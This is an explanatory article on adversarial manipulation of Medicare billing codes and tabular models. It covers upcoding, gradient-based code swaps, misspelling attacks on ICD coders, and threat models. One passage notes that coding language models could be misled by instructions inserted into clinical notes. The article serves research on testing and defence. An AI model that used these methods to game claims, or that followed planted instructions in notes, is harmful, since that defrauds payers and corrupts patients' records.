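# Adversarial manipulation of billing codes and other structured data

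## Billing codes, payment and the idea of an adversarial input

Adversarial manipulation of structured data means deliberately choosing entries in a record so that the system processing it gives the result the submitter wants. Structured data consists of fixed fields, such as a category picked from a list, a date or an amount. Loan applications, tax returns and insurance claims all take this form, and the people who fill in the fields usually have a stake in the outcome. The system that processes the record may be a model that has learned patterns from past records or a formula that officials wrote by hand.

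Medical billing in the United States is the main case here. A provider (a hospital or doctor) requests payment by sending a payer (an insurer or government programme) a claim that lists coded diagnoses and services. The rules below are those of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, and the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on it.

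### From medical record to payment

A hypothetical 74-year-old patient spends six days in hospital with an infection. Her doctors write notes, order tests and, when she leaves, write a discharge summary. Coding for hospital stays typically starts from this summary, according to *Upcoding in medicare* (Joiner, Lin and Pantano, 2024). It lists the diagnoses and procedures, describes the course of the stay, and includes laboratory values, imaging results and notes from consulting specialists.

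A medical coder then translates the summary into standard codes. A diagnosis code represents a patient's condition, and a procedure code represents a service performed. Federal law requires coders to follow the 121-page *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), issued by CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), when assigning diagnosis codes. If the record is unclear, the coder should ask the doctor. For most diagnoses on an inpatient claim, the hospital also reports whether the condition was present on admission or arose later.

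The finished claim lists one principal diagnosis, which is the main reason for the stay, and up to 24 secondary diagnoses and 25 procedures. A program called the grouper uses these fields, along with a few others such as sex and discharge status, to assign the stay to a payment group, a class of stays that Medicare pays at one rate. CMS's *Defining the Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Groups (MS-DRGs), Version 43.1* (2026) explains how the grouper does this. The principal diagnosis determines the broad area of medicine. Procedures determine whether the stay counts as surgical, and a stay with several operations is assigned to the most resource-intensive surgical class among them. Secondary diagnoses determine the severity level. CMS sorts every diagnosis code into one of three classes according to how much extra hospital resource it indicates as a secondary diagnosis: major complication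 or comorbidity, ordinary complication or comorbidity, or neither. (A comorbidity is a condition the patient already had on arrival.) For fiscal 2026 there were 346 base groups, which were split by severity into 772 payment groups, according to MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024).

The payment itself is a multiplication:

payment = base rate × weight of the payment group

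The weight expresses how costly patients in that group are compared with the average. Medicare's operating base rate was $6,753 in fiscal 2026. The *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* from IHA, a hospital association, gives $6,848.98 for fiscal 2027. Medicare then adjusts payments for local wages, teaching hospitals, low-income patients and extremely costly stays. These adjustments matter to a hospital's budget but don't change the role of the codes.

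Suppose the invented patient's infection has the code D10. She also has a long-standing illness, D20, which belongs to neither severity class. D30 is an ordinary complication, and D40 is a major one. With an invented base rate of $7,000, the possible claims pay as follows.

| Secondary diagnoses on the claim | Severity level | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| D20 | none | 0.8 | $5,600 |
| D20, D30 | complication | 1.1 | $7,700 |
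| D20, D30, D40 | major complication | 1.6 | $11,200 |
| D40 | major complication | 1.6 | $11,200 |

Only the most severe class of code on a claim counts toward payment. A single code of the right class doubles the payment, but adding D30 to a claim that already has D40 changes nothing, and a hospital could list twenty codes like D20 without earning more.

The effect of a code on payment also depends on the other entries in the claim. CMS disregards a secondary diagnosis as a complication when it is closely related to the principal diagnosis, so D30 might count when D10 is the principal diagnosis but not when another condition is. Certain preventable harms, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery, do not affect the payment group when the hospital reports that they arose during the stay. The present-on-admission field can therefore change the payment too, even though it does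 not describe an illness. Anyone who studies manipulation of claims has to consider combinations of entries, because examining codes one at a time would miss most of these effects.

### Risk adjustment: payment for recorded conditions

Medicare also pays private insurers to cover people who choose them, through a program called Medicare Advantage. In 2025 it covered 55 percent of those eligible. Medicare pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, whether or not the member goes into hospital. Insurers with sicker members need more money, so Medicare uses risk adjustment, paying more for enrollees whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) describes the basic calculation, in which Medicare multiplies the plan's base rate by a risk score built from the enrollee's diagnoses, age, sex and a few other characteristics.

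The score is a sum. With invented numbers, let the base rate be $1,000 a month and let the patient's age and sex contribute 0.4. A first chronic condition adds 0.3, a second adds 0.2, and the two together add a further 0.1, because the real model also pays extra for some pairs of conditions. With no condition on file the insurer receives $400 a month. With one it receives $700, and with both $1,000. Recording the second condition is worth $3,600 over a year. (Among closely related conditions the model generally counts only the most severe, so the sum does not grow with every code.)

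The two schemes reward different entries. Joiner and colleagues point out that hospital payment depends on the acute events that led to one admission, while the risk score accumulates chronic conditions and is meant to capture the cost of all care over a year. Hospitals gain from a higher payment group and insurers from a higher risk score, so an insurer that checks its hospitals' claims for inflated codes still has an incentive to report more diagnoses to Medicare. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, explains this behavior as ordinary economics: "people generally do what they are paid to do."

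The source of a diagnosis can affect whether it counts toward a patient's risk score. Insurers have been able to add diagnoses by reviewing old charts, even when the diagnoses weren't linked to a specific visit. Under its *CY 2027 Rate Announcement*, CMS will leave diagnoses from these unlinked chart reviews out of the risk score starting in 2027, except for people who switch insurers.

### A public formula and a hidden model

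Someone who wants to profit from the choice of codes faces two systems. One is the payment formula, the rule that determines payment from the codes. The other is the claims model, a learned model that a payer uses to score claims for approval, denial or suspected fraud.

The hospital payment formula is public down to the source code. Anyone can download the grouper, the manual that documents its logic, and the Java source from CMS's *MS-DRG Classifications and Software* page, which says the source is provided "for transparency". CMS also releases a test version before each year's rules take effect, so that the public can work out what the proposals would do. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) adds the weight of every payment group and complete lists of the codes that raise severity and of the exclusions. Hospitals need this information to know what Medicare will pay them and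 to comment on proposed rules. But it also lets anyone run any number of imaginary claims through the real formula without CMS knowing.

When an insurer's model reviews a claim, the provider sees only the decision. Samuel Finlayson, then a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, reported what clinicians had told him about these models in a set of answers to critics, Finlayson (2019), *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*. Most felt that they got no formal feedback from insurers and could see no pattern in which combinations of codes led to denial. Several codes often fit the same diagnosis or procedure, and doctors could not tell which ones insurers would resist.

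In computer security, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals and training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see how the model labels them (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). The payment formula is a white-box target because an attacker can know it completely. A claims model is a black-box target, and it is harder to probe than a model in a laboratory because each query is a real claim for a real patient.

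The two systems also fail differently. When a hospital adds an unjustified D40 to the invented claim, the formula works as designed, but its input is false. A fraud detector that passes the same claim has misclassified it, and better training might correct that error. In practice a manipulator has to account for both systems at once, because the codes that pay most under the formula may be the same ones that lead the detector to flag the claim.

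### What makes an input adversarial

The idea of an adversarial input predates its association with doctored photographs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that most methods for learning from data assume that the learner does not affect the data. Spammers break this assumption by altering their messages in response to the filter, and the paper lists fraud detection among the fields where the same thing happens. Updating a model as the data change is not enough, because the changes depend on the model itself.

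Dalvi and colleagues described the situation as a game. A classifier sorts records into malicious and innocent, and an adversary may alter a malicious record x into a new one, x′. Each altered field has a cost, and the cost of the whole alteration, W(x, x′), is the sum. Write ΔU for what the adversary gains when a record that would have been caught gets through. The adversary looks for the cheapest x′ that the classifier accepts, and submits it only if

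W(x, x′) < ΔU

Suppose a false claim would bring in $5,000. If changing one field is enough to get the claim accepted and costs $200 in staff time and expected penalties, the adversary changes it. If acceptance requires a forged laboratory report that costs $6,000, the adversary leaves the claim alone. A defender therefore only needs to make deception cost more than it brings in. In the paper's experiments on spam, a classifier that anticipated the adversary could greatly outperform an ordinary one. The theory assumed that each side knew everything about the other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and showed how an attacker could probe certain simple classifiers to learn enough to attack them. Their methods covered yes-or-no features, and whether a billing code appears on a claim is a feature of that kind.

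Research then came to focus on images. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make an accurate neural network mislabel a picture, and for several years "adversarial example" usually meant a tiny, carefully computed change. Gilmer and colleagues objected that few real attackers are limited to such small changes. Someone streaming a stolen boxing match, for example, can crop the picture heavily as long as viewers can still follow the fight. They argued that what matters about an adversarial example is "that an adversary supplied it, not that the example ..." They added that hand-written rules can be fooled too, and described the whole subject as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. On this view, the subject includes payment formulas, even though they aren't trained on data.

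Finlayson's FAQ defines adversarial examples broadly, including any method of crafting one's data to influence the algorithm that processes them, even guess-and-check, as long as the person has adversarial intent. Under this definition, an adversarial example is an input that an interested party chooses to make a model give the output that party wants. A billing clerk who resubmits a claim with different codes until one version goes through has produced an adversarial example.

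Under this broad definition, nothing on a claim shows whether it is adversarial. Two hospitals may send identical claims, one because the codes describe the patient and the other because it found that those codes pay, and only the second claim is adversarial. A narrower definition requires the model to make a mistake, but this is also hard to apply in billing, since payer and provider may disagree about which decision would have been the mistake.

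### The 2019 warning about billing codes

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a technical paper about medical images, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) remarked in passing that an attacker could pick codes that are "individually truthful" but together bring an abnormally high payment. The idea then reached a wider public in *Science* in March 2019, when Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that adversarial techniques could "automate the discovery of code combinations" that maximise payment or make rejection least likely.

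This was a forecast. The experiments that the article drew on had fooled three medical image classifiers, and none had involved billing codes. The authors wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". They expected such attacks because providers had long shaped their records to influence payers, informal gaming was extremely common, and insurers were using machine learning for more of their decisions. In the FAQ, Finlayson said that providers were already stumbling upon favourable combinations or finding them by guess-and-check. He also said he knew that some providers were investing heavily in software to optimise billing, but he named none.

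In the article's main example, providers leave out an accurate code but make no false statement. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. According to Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised providers not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to deny claims that combined the two. It told them to bill instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension.

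The article's sourcing is a little loose. It cites a 2005 paper in *Diabetes Care* for the advice, and the code comes from an edition of the classification that American providers stopped using in 2015. So the example illustrates a tactic but doesn't show what insurers deny today.

### False, selective and complete coding

The example helps to separate three kinds of conduct that look alike in payment data. Return to the patient with the infection.

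Her claim is falsely coded if it lists D40 and her record does not support it. This is the core of upcoding, the reporting of codes that bring a higher payment than the patient's condition or care justifies. For hospital stays, Joiner and colleagues list the forms that auditors look for: choosing a base group with a higher weight than the case warrants, adding an unsupported complication, marking a condition as present on admission when it was not, and billing separately for services that belong under one payment. Doctors can also upcode by billing for a more complex visit than the one that took place. Doing any of this on purpose is fraud. Medicare takes back overpayments that result from honest errors.

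Selective true coding means listing only conditions the patient has, but choosing which ones to list based on how the payer is expected to decide. The metabolic syndrome advice is an example. Finlayson and colleagues placed it in a "gray zone" between fraud and well-intentioned good practice, noting that it arguably served patients who needed coverage as much as doctors who wanted payment. The official guidelines are stricter. For outpatient visits, CMS and NCHS instruct coders to code all documented conditions that coexist at the time of the visit and that require or affect care. A coder who omits such a condition because it would trigger a denial does not meet this standard, even if every remaining code is accurate. Selection can also work in the other direction. An insurer that searches charts for missed diagnoses but never for unsupported ones may bias the record without submitting anything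 false.

Legitimate complete coding follows the instruction as written, regardless of the effect on payment. In the invented example, if the hospital used to overlook D30 and now records it whenever the chart supports it, the hospital receives $2,100 more for each such stay without breaking any rule.

The word "upcoding" does not follow these distinctions. Joiner and colleagues note that regulations do not define it. Dowd quotes a definition from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, under which upcoding is coding a patient as more complex than would happen "if payment were unrelated to complexity". By that definition, a hospital that codes more thoroughly because it is paid more for doing so is upcoding, even if every code is true. Dowd accordingly speaks of both legal and fraudulent upcoding. "Coding intensity" is a more neutral term for the number and severity of diagnoses recorded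 for comparable patients, whether or not they are justified, and it is what researchers can measure most directly. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) attributes the higher coding intensity of private plans partly to fuller documentation and partly to fraudulent data, but acknowledges that the available data are often insufficient to separate the causes. This uncertainty matters because coding, together with the enrolment of healthier members, accounts for a projected $76 billion of extra spending in the programme in a single year.

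A test or detector needs different evidence for each category. Comparing the claim with the medical record can expose false coding. To find a selective omission, a reviewer has to look for information in the record that the claim leaves out, which a model trained only on submitted claims is not trained on.

### When to intervene

Finlayson and colleagues did not call for immediate regulation. They considered whether to act early or wait, a question familiar from the early internet, whose designers deliberately left many problems for users to solve at the edges of the network as they arose. Jonathan Zittrain, a co-author of the article, had named this the procrastination principle. Applied to medical algorithms, it favours waiting, because rules written too early may rest on a wrong picture of the attacker and burden everyone without stopping any attacks. The case for acting early is that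 systems and procedures are easier to make resilient before they are established. They rejected outright a ban on vulnerable algorithms until they become robust, arguing that adequate robustness was not in sight and that the delay could harm patients more than the attacks would. They preferred modest steps through existing regulation, such as extending the standards for hospital laboratories and storing a digital fingerprint of data at the moment of capture.

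Their own account of hospitals weakens the internet comparison, because procrastination works where repairs are quick, and medical software is notoriously hard to update. According to the 2018 paper, most American hospitals in 2013 still used a diagnosis classification published in 1978, more than twenty years after its successor appeared. A defence that requires new software in every hospital may arrive long after the attack. The payment formula is easier to repair, since the law requires CMS to revise the payment groups and their weights at least once a year.

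## Why attacks built for images and text do not fit codes

Researchers developed most methods for making adversarial examples using images, which consist of many thousands of numbers that can each change slightly without anyone noticing. The usual methods fail on claims without modification because a claim consists of a few codes from a fixed list, and those codes can't be changed by small amounts. Some of the methods work after modest changes.

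### The standard image attack

A neural network receives a picture as a list of brightness values and computes a score for each possible label. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss.

To do this, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker brightens every pixel whose gradient is positive and darkens every pixel whose gradient is negative, all by the same small amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times. Finlayson and colleagues used PGD to fool their three medical image classifiers. Each step is

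xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is the correct label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a set limit ε from its original value.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Imagine a model that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. Changing one pixel by 2 levels out of 255 moves the score by 0.02. Changing every pixel by 2 levels in the most harmful direction moves it by 200, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 2. Real networks are more complicated, but Finlayson and colleagues note that researchers generally trace adversarial examples to the parts of a network that behave like such a sum.

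Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the usual definition. If f(x) is the label that the model assigns to x, then an altered picture x′ is adversarial when

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The subscript p indicates how distance is measured. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of values that changed. For pictures, a small ε ensures that the altered file is still a picture, that a viewer is unlikely to notice the change, and that the correct label stays the same, but it ensures none of these things when the input is a set of codes.

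### A gradient step on a code

Suppose a field can hold one of three codes, A, B or C. A network needs numbers, so programmers commonly use one-hot encoding, which represents A as (1,0,0), B as (0,1,0) and C as (0,0,1). The record contains A, and the attacker finds that the gradient is (−3, 2, 1). A step of size 0.1 along the gradient gives

(1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (−3, 2, 1) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)

The network can score this vector, and the score may be what the attacker wants, but nobody can submit a claim that is 70 percent code A, 20 percent code B and 10 percent code C. FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient, gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), whose entries don't add up to one.

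The obvious repair is to set the largest entry to one and the rest to zero. This turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) back into A, so the attack has changed nothing. If the attacker keeps going until the second entry overtakes the first, rounding changes the record to B. The gradient at A approximates how the model's score changes close to A, and B isn't close, so the score for B may be quite different from the estimate.

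*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that runs attacks from other domains on tables with and without this kind of repair. AURORA treats a categorical field as valid only if every entry is zero or one and exactly one category is active.

Numbering the codes instead of using one-hot encoding doesn't help much. A step from code 17 to code 18 gives a valid code, but the numbers are arbitrary, and code 18 may describe an unrelated disease.

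### What distance measures on a claim

The straight-line distance between A and B is

√((1−0)² + (0−1)² + (0−0)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

The distance between A and C is the same, and so is the distance between any two different codes in a list of 70,000. A limit of ε = 1 therefore forbids every swap, while a limit of 1.5 permits any single swap. No limit allows swaps between similar diseases and forbids the others.

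Records that mix codes with amounts create another problem. If the amount billed is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit large enough to permit one code swap also lets the amount move across its whole range. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that an attacker must then either severely restrict category changes or allow disproportionately large changes elsewhere. When they applied FGSM to Adult, a common benchmark dataset, the altered records visibly departed from the pattern of the real ones.

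The hierarchy of a disease classification helps only partly in measuring the distance between codes. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are next to each other under the same heading in the older ICD-9 classification but have different causes and almost never appear together in one patient's records. Open and closed fractures of the same bone are also neighbours, although a single fracture cannot be both.

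Counting the changed fields is more useful than measuring L2 or L∞ distance. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, consider the count particularly relevant because it reflects how feasible an attack would be and how many resources it would take. They regard L2 and L∞ as meaningful only when all fields are numeric and share a scale. But the count doesn't measure how much a change matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a loan application on which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one field changes, but the applicant is now a worse risk and a lender would be right to refuse the loan.

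AURORA's distance limit shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Changing a category alters two positions in the one-hot vector, so the limit allows two changed positions for every categorical field, plus an allowance for numeric fields. A record can therefore count as close to the original even if every category has changed.

### Images, text and codes compared

Text shares some features with codes and some with images. *Evasion Attacks* describes language as discrete, constrained by meaning and sensitive to how software splits it into pieces.

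| | Image | Text | Codes on a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of change | A slight shift in a pixel, usually across the whole picture | A character, word or sentence | A whole code, which the attacker adds, removes or replaces |
| Order | The position of every pixel matters | Word order carries meaning | Mostly none within a visit, apart from the principal diagnosis and some sequencing rules |
| Validity | Any values within the permitted range make a picture | Misspelt or clumsy text is still text | Each code must exist and obey the rules that link it to other fields |
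| Who would notice | Anyone who looks closely | A fluent reader | A coder, clinician or auditor, or software that compares records |
| What counts as a small change | A small numerical distance | Few edits that keep the meaning | No agreed measure |
| What fixes the true answer | The thing in the picture | The meaning of the passage | The patient's condition and care, for which the medical record is the evidence |

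An attacker replacing a word can use the words on either side to rule out substitutes that don't fit. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), whose *MedAttacker* targets models that predict disease from patients' records, note that the diagnosis codes within a visit have no sequence, though the visits themselves do. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues therefore use statistics instead, accepting a related code as a substitute only if it appears often enough in records that contain the original code.

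Real claims do have some order, however. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025), a paper on automatic coding, lists two requirements that its own system does not model: choosing the principal diagnosis, and following "code first" instructions, which require certain codes to come before others. Swapping the principal diagnosis with a secondary one can change the payment even though the codes stay the same. A test that treats a claim as an unordered set would miss this.

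### Plausible, visible and possibly correct

An image attacker relies on changes too small for people to see. An auditor can read a swapped billing code as easily as the original, so the manipulator has to make the new code believable alongside the rest of the claim and, if anyone checks, the medical record. Itzhakev and colleagues argue that hiding a change in a table depends on keeping the fields consistent with each other, not on keeping the change small. They add that spotting a manipulated record takes expert knowledge, and that having experts inspect every record is neither objective nor practical. They instead use software to measure how anomalous a record is.

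He and colleagues take a similar approach, reporting the share of altered records that both fool the model and remain statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones. This is a sensible way to estimate whether a manipulated claim would get through automated screening, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true, because a false claim for a common complication may look ordinary and an honest claim for a patient with a rare combination of diseases may look suspicious.

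The correct answer is also less stable for codes than for images. A few altered pixels don't change the patient's lungs, so any resulting change in the model's diagnosis is an error. But if someone falsely replaces the hypothetical code D20 with D40, a model that then predicts higher costs has responded correctly to a false input, as the payment formula does. A tester who counts every changed output as a failure will therefore exaggerate the model's weakness and may penalise it for using clinically important information.

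This contrast with images has limits in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues observe that even specialist radiologists disagree about well-defined tasks, so an attacker who chooses borderline images can make the manipulation hard to detect. In billing, too, several codes sometimes fit one patient equally well. In such cases, even an expert or the record may not settle which output was right.

### What carries over from images and text

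The gradient still contains useful information about codes if the attacker uses it to rank whole swaps. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this idea for text. *White-to-Black* (2019) spells out the calculation, which represents a swap as −1 in the position of the old symbol and +1 in the position of the new one. The estimated change in the loss is then the gradient at the new position minus the gradient at the old one. With the gradient (−3, 2, 1) from the earlier example:

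- replacing A with B: 2 − (−3) = 5
- replacing A with C: 1 − (−3) = 4

The attacker would try B first. Both candidates are real codes, so fractional codes are no longer a problem. But the estimate is still local, so the attacker has to run the model on the altered record to find out whether the swap works.

Another option is to treat the fractions as probabilities. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) turns the choice among categories into a continuous problem that gradient methods can solve. The attack searches over probabilities, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) means a 70 percent chance of choosing A, 20 percent for B and 10 percent for C, and every draw gives a real code.

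Many networks also convert each code into an embedding, a learned list of numbers that tends to place codes with similar uses near each other. Distances between embeddings vary, so they can reflect this similarity, while the constant √2 cannot. A method by He and colleagues trains a model to compress a whole record into a similar list of numbers, moves that list along the gradient, and converts the result back into valid categories. Across six datasets, this produced far fewer outliers than the usual attacks, provided the conversion back was accurate. But the distances depend on the data and the training task, and codes with nearby embeddings aren't necessarily medically interchangeable.

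Gradients can make attacks on diagnosis codes very efficient. In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that predicted heart failure from the diagnosis codes of 7,314 patients. Their gradient-guided method made at most six changes per patient and succeeded in 94 percent of cases, with an average of 20 queries. A search that used only the model's outputs, adding the best single change at each round, needed 58,000 queries and succeeded in 84 percent. On Yelp reviews, the same gradient-guided method succeeded in 97 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for TextFooler, an attack designed for text.

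These results weaken the claim that codes need entirely separate methods, as does a review by Dyrmishi and colleagues in which 13 of the 19 gradient attacks on tables were adapted from image attacks. They suggest that small changes to existing attacks may often be enough, although categories and rules linking several fields tend to need special treatment. Their review offers little direct evidence about billing. Of its 53 studies, 24 concern tables in general, 19 cybersecurity, five finance, and five other areas such as access control and online advertising.

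Attacking a real claims model would also be harder than the heart failure experiment. Bao and colleagues' method requires the model's gradients and confidence scores, whereas a provider typically sees only a decision. The method also uses no medical knowledge, so the altered histories may not be believable. The result is more relevant to a payer testing its own model, since the payer has the gradients and can add rules about which changes make sense.

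Text attacks are closer to what codes require because they already make discrete changes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a widely used framework that divides these attacks into a set of permitted edits and a method for searching among them. This structure stays the same when the edits swap codes instead of words. Ye and colleagues could therefore use existing text attacks as baselines on patients' records. Their method, which selects a visit and then a code, had the highest average success rate.

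Synonym substitution is harder to apply to codes. In text, an attacker can often replace a word with a synonym without changing the correct answer. A disease classification gives different conditions different codes, so swapping one code for another usually changes the claim's meaning. Ye and colleagues allow only substitutes from the same ICD-9 category. This is a rough approximation of synonymy, because a single category can contain both type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

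### Changing the notes instead of the codes

Text attacks apply directly to billing when software assigns codes from clinical notes, because an attacker can alter the notes so that the software produces the wrong claim. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Raja and Tuwani, 2020) tested this with misspellings.

They used discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, which human coders had already labelled. Their target was a neural network that predicted the 50 most frequent codes. They left out rarer codes because attacking them would have been too easy: adding or deleting a few keywords could be enough to change the prediction. The attack worked as follows:

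1. Use the gradient to find the word with the greatest influence on the loss.
2. Generate every version of that word with one typing error, such as a missing letter, two letters in the wrong order or a neighbouring key.
3. Keep the version that reduces the network's accuracy most.
4. Repeat with a different word, up to a limit of 10, 20 or 30 words.

Raja and Tuwani found that 62 percent of the network's five highest-ranked codes matched those of the human coders when the text had no misspellings. As a control, they also misspelled words chosen at random.

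| Way of choosing words | 10 misspelt | 20 misspelt | 30 misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 54.9% | 46.2% | 37.7% |
| At random | 59.2% | 57.4% | 56.7% |

Before the attack, about three of the top five codes were correct. After 30 misspellings, fewer than two were, although the attack had changed less than 3 percent of the words in summaries that averaged about 1,400 words. Misspelling randomly chosen words did much less damage. Even then, the program picked the most harmful misspelling of each word, so ordinary typing errors would probably do even less.

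One likely reason for the network's weakness is its fixed vocabulary. The researchers replaced words that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries with a single marker for unknown words. The network could therefore treat a misspelt "tracheostomy" as an unknown word, though a nurse would easily recognise it. A person comparing the claim with the notes would still find the error, but an automated auditor with the same weakness might not.

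The experiment shows that the network was fragile, but it does not show that anyone could profit from that. The attack required the network's gradients and the correct codes, and it was designed only to make the predictions worse, not to produce codes that pay more. On a few summaries, the misspellings improved the predictions.

Automatic coding has changed considerably since then. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on the 50 most frequent codes from the same hospital database. They report micro-F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses correct codes or adds wrong ones. An older network of the same general type as Raja and Tuwani's scored 62.5. One language model scored at most 18.2 when given only instructions and examples, but 72.6 after training on coded summaries. Hospitals have begun to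 use such systems. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) describes one that a hospital built into its routine coding, and *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes another, from Oracle Health, that assigns codes for doctors' visits.

Nobody appears to have published a deliberate attack on a language model that assigns billing codes, so it is unclear how far the 2020 result applies to such models. A more accurate model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Training on notes with abbreviations and typing errors might weaken the misspelling attack, but a model could still be sensitive to wording. *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, coded well only when notes repeated the official code descriptions word for word. In *Searching Clinical Data Using Generative AI* (2025), researchers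 reworded code descriptions and asked a search system to find the matching codes. The best version of the system was right 80 percent of the time on one dataset and 88 percent on another, while other versions were right only 52 and 44 percent of the time.

Language models are also open to a kind of attack that the 2020 network was not, because they can follow instructions in the text they process. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that attackers have fooled language models acting as judges by inserting text into the passages under review. A sentence in a clinical note that addresses the coding software might work the same way. Tests of such a system should include inserted instructions and rewording as well as misspellings, and should check whether the software assigns a code that the patient's record does not support.

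## Stating what an attacker can change and at what cost

Anyone who tests a claims model needs a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and will spend. Without one, a program that searches for attacks will find records that nobody could submit, or that would cost more to produce than they would bring in.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, a system for testing neural networks on tables, reduce the attacker's task to three conditions. Given a record x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

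M(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ satisfies T, and Cost(δ) ≤ B

Here M is the model, T is the set of validity constraints and B is the attack budget. A tester might fill in the threat model for the hospital patient with the infection D10 as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The hospital's billing department |
| Goal | A higher payment group, without a fraud flag |
| Knowledge | The whole payment formula, but only the decisions of the claims model |
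| Mutable features | The principal diagnosis, the secondary diagnoses and their present-on-admission entries |
| Fixed features | Age, sex, dates of admission and discharge |
| Validity constraints | The payer's rules on the date of discharge |
| Cost | Staff and doctors' time, expected repayments and penalties |
| Gain | The extra payment |

What an attacker can change, and how easily, depends on who the attacker is. An insurer seeking a higher risk score can search old charts for diagnoses but can't invent a hospital stay as easily as a hospital can. A loan applicant can misstate a job but can't change the lender's own record of past repayments.

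### The rules a record must obey

The simplest constraint limits a field to permitted values. Medicare runs claims for hospital stays through the Medicare Code Editor, a program that checks the information that goes to the grouper. CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025) describes these checks, called edits. The program looks up each diagnosis and procedure code in a table of valid codes. If a code isn't there, the contractor that handles the claim for Medicare returns the claim to the hospital. Some diagnosis codes also require a seventh character and are invalid without it.

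Other constraints protect fields that the attacker can't change. A hospital could in principle alter the patient's age on a claim, but the false age would not get past the age check when contractors run it in batches, because they then use the age in CMS's own records. A tester should therefore ask both who fills in a field and which copy of it the payer uses.

A field such as the principal diagnosis holds exactly one category, so its one-hot encoding must contain exactly one 1. A claim can list up to 24 secondary diagnoses, so a tester can give each possible code its own 0-or-1 entry and cap the sum at 24. The principal diagnosis cannot also be listed as a secondary diagnosis. The contractor deletes such a duplicate because it could wrongly move the claim to a higher severity level.

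Arithmetic links connect several fields. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, use the monthly instalment on a loan as an example:

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

An attacker who changes the term of a loan must also change the monthly payment, or the record contradicts itself. For example, the payment on a $10,000 loan at 1 percent a month is $888.49 over 12 months and $470.73 over 24. Hospital claims have similar links between fields. One procedure code describes more than four days of continuous breathing support, and claims-editing software checks it against the length of the stay.

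Finally, some codes are not allowed together. The diagnosis classification marks certain pairs as mutually exclusive, such as the congenital and acquired forms of the same condition. CMS has separate rules for services by doctors and outpatient departments, called the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI). CMS's *Medicare NCCI FAQ Library* explains that when a provider reports both codes of a listed pair for one patient on one day, Medicare normally pays for only one of them. NCCI also limits the number of units for many services and sets rules for add-on codes, which describe extra work done alongside a main procedure and rarely qualify for payment alone.

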